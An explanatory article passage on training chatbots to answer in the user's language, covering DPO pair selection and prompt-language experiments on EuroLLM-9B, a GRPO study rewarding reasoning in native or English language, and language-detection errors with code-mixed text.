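If the scores averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the researchers looked for a rejected answer with a score near 4, two standard deviations below the mean. Such an answer is clearly worse than the chosen one but is usually still an attempt at the task, whereas the worst answer might be gibberish. The researchers then tuned the chatbot on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers with DPO.

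The paper is inconsistent about whether the two answers in a pair share a language. According to its main description, the data combines a separate dataset for each language, which would give only same-language pairs. But its experiment on prompt language includes pairs whose chosen and rejected answers are in different languages. The experiment tests three options for the prompt's language: the chosen answer's language, the rejected answer's language, or one picked at random from the seven.

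The table shows how each version changed the scores of EuroLLM-9B, a European open model, on tests such as reading comprehension and general knowledge.

| Test language | Score before | Prompt matches chosen answer | Random prompt language | Prompt matches rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | 47.4 | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | 56.8 | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
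| Spanish | 51.8 | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | 52.2 | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | 54.3 | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

Writing the prompt in the same language as the chosen answer worked best for every language except Italian, which has only three test sets and unusually variable results. This is probably because matching the prompt to the rejected answer instead trains the chatbot to favor replies in a language the user did not write in.

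Whether mixing languages helps is less clear. Training a separate model on each language's own pairs raised scores by an average of 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 for the best multilingual version. Without Italian, the least reliable language, the average gains were 0.2 points for the separate models and 0.7 for the multilingual version, so the result depends on whether Italian is included.

Open-ended answers also improved. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, acting as judge, preferred the tuned EuroLLM to the original in all seven languages, with length-corrected win rates from 53.8% to 58.4%. A second judge also favoured the tuned model in every language, with win rates from 51.1% to 56.9%, but no people judged the answers.

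The language offset was small in this experiment. EuroLLM's average rewards differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, against a standard deviation of about 6 within each language. The chosen and rejected answers were so far apart in score that an offset of that size would seldom reverse their order. All seven languages are European and use the Latin script, so offsets could be larger with Hindi or Hebrew.

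### Rewards for using the user's language

Developers can also reward a model directly for using a particular language. Dobler and colleagues studied this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to one prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles and other tasks with checkable answers, in 11 languages.

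The study's "native" reward is for reasoning in the prompt's language, and its "English" reward is for reasoning in English whatever the prompt's language. Both rewards apply to the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, and a model could reason in English and still reply in Swahili. The study therefore does not directly measure any loss in performance from writing the answer itself in the user's language.

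A correct answer earned 1 point, plus 0.5 for the required format and 0.5 for reasoning in the rewarded language. A wrong answer earned nothing, so its language could never lift it above a correct one. The deductions in HelpSteer3, by contrast, can put a poor Chinese answer above an excellent Japanese one.

Suppose a model writes four answers, all in the required format. The actual study used eight.

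| Answer | Reward | Compared with the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, rewarded language | 2.0 | +1.125 |
| Correct, other language | 1.5 | +0.625 |
| Wrong, rewarded language | 0 | −0.875 |
| Wrong, other language | 0 | −0.875 |

Training still reinforces the correct answer in the other language, but less strongly. If all four answers were correct and half used the rewarded language, the rewards would be 2.0 and 1.5, with an average of 1.75, so training would discourage the other language.

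The rewards worked as intended in the languages used for training. Models trained with the English reward reasoned in English in 90.7% of their answers, and those trained with the native reward reasoned in the training language in 94.9%.

Models trained with the native reward were less accurate than those trained with the English reward, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German. For the smallest Gemma model, it exceeded 10 points on easy mathematics in some languages. These figures compare two language rewards with each other and don't measure the effect of either against no language reward.

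The averages also leave out the hardest cases. Dobler and colleagues used the native reward only if a model already reasoned in the language at least 2.5% of the time, since training cannot reinforce something that never occurs. If a model almost never reasons in Telugu, for example, they did not measure what would be lost by making it do so.

Training in one language did not reliably teach models to reason in whatever language the user wrote in. When prompted in languages they had not trained on, models with the native reward reasoned in their training language 51.0% of the time and in the prompt's language 35.0% of the time. Models trained on all 11 languages consistently reasoned in the prompt's language, even when it was new to them.

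A language reward also requires a program to identify the language, and that program can mislabel mixed text. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues put Hindi content inside English sentences, a common identification tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the English cut-off to mislabelled prompts raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%. A chatbot rewarded for matching a single detected language could be penalised for replying naturally to someone who mixes two languages.
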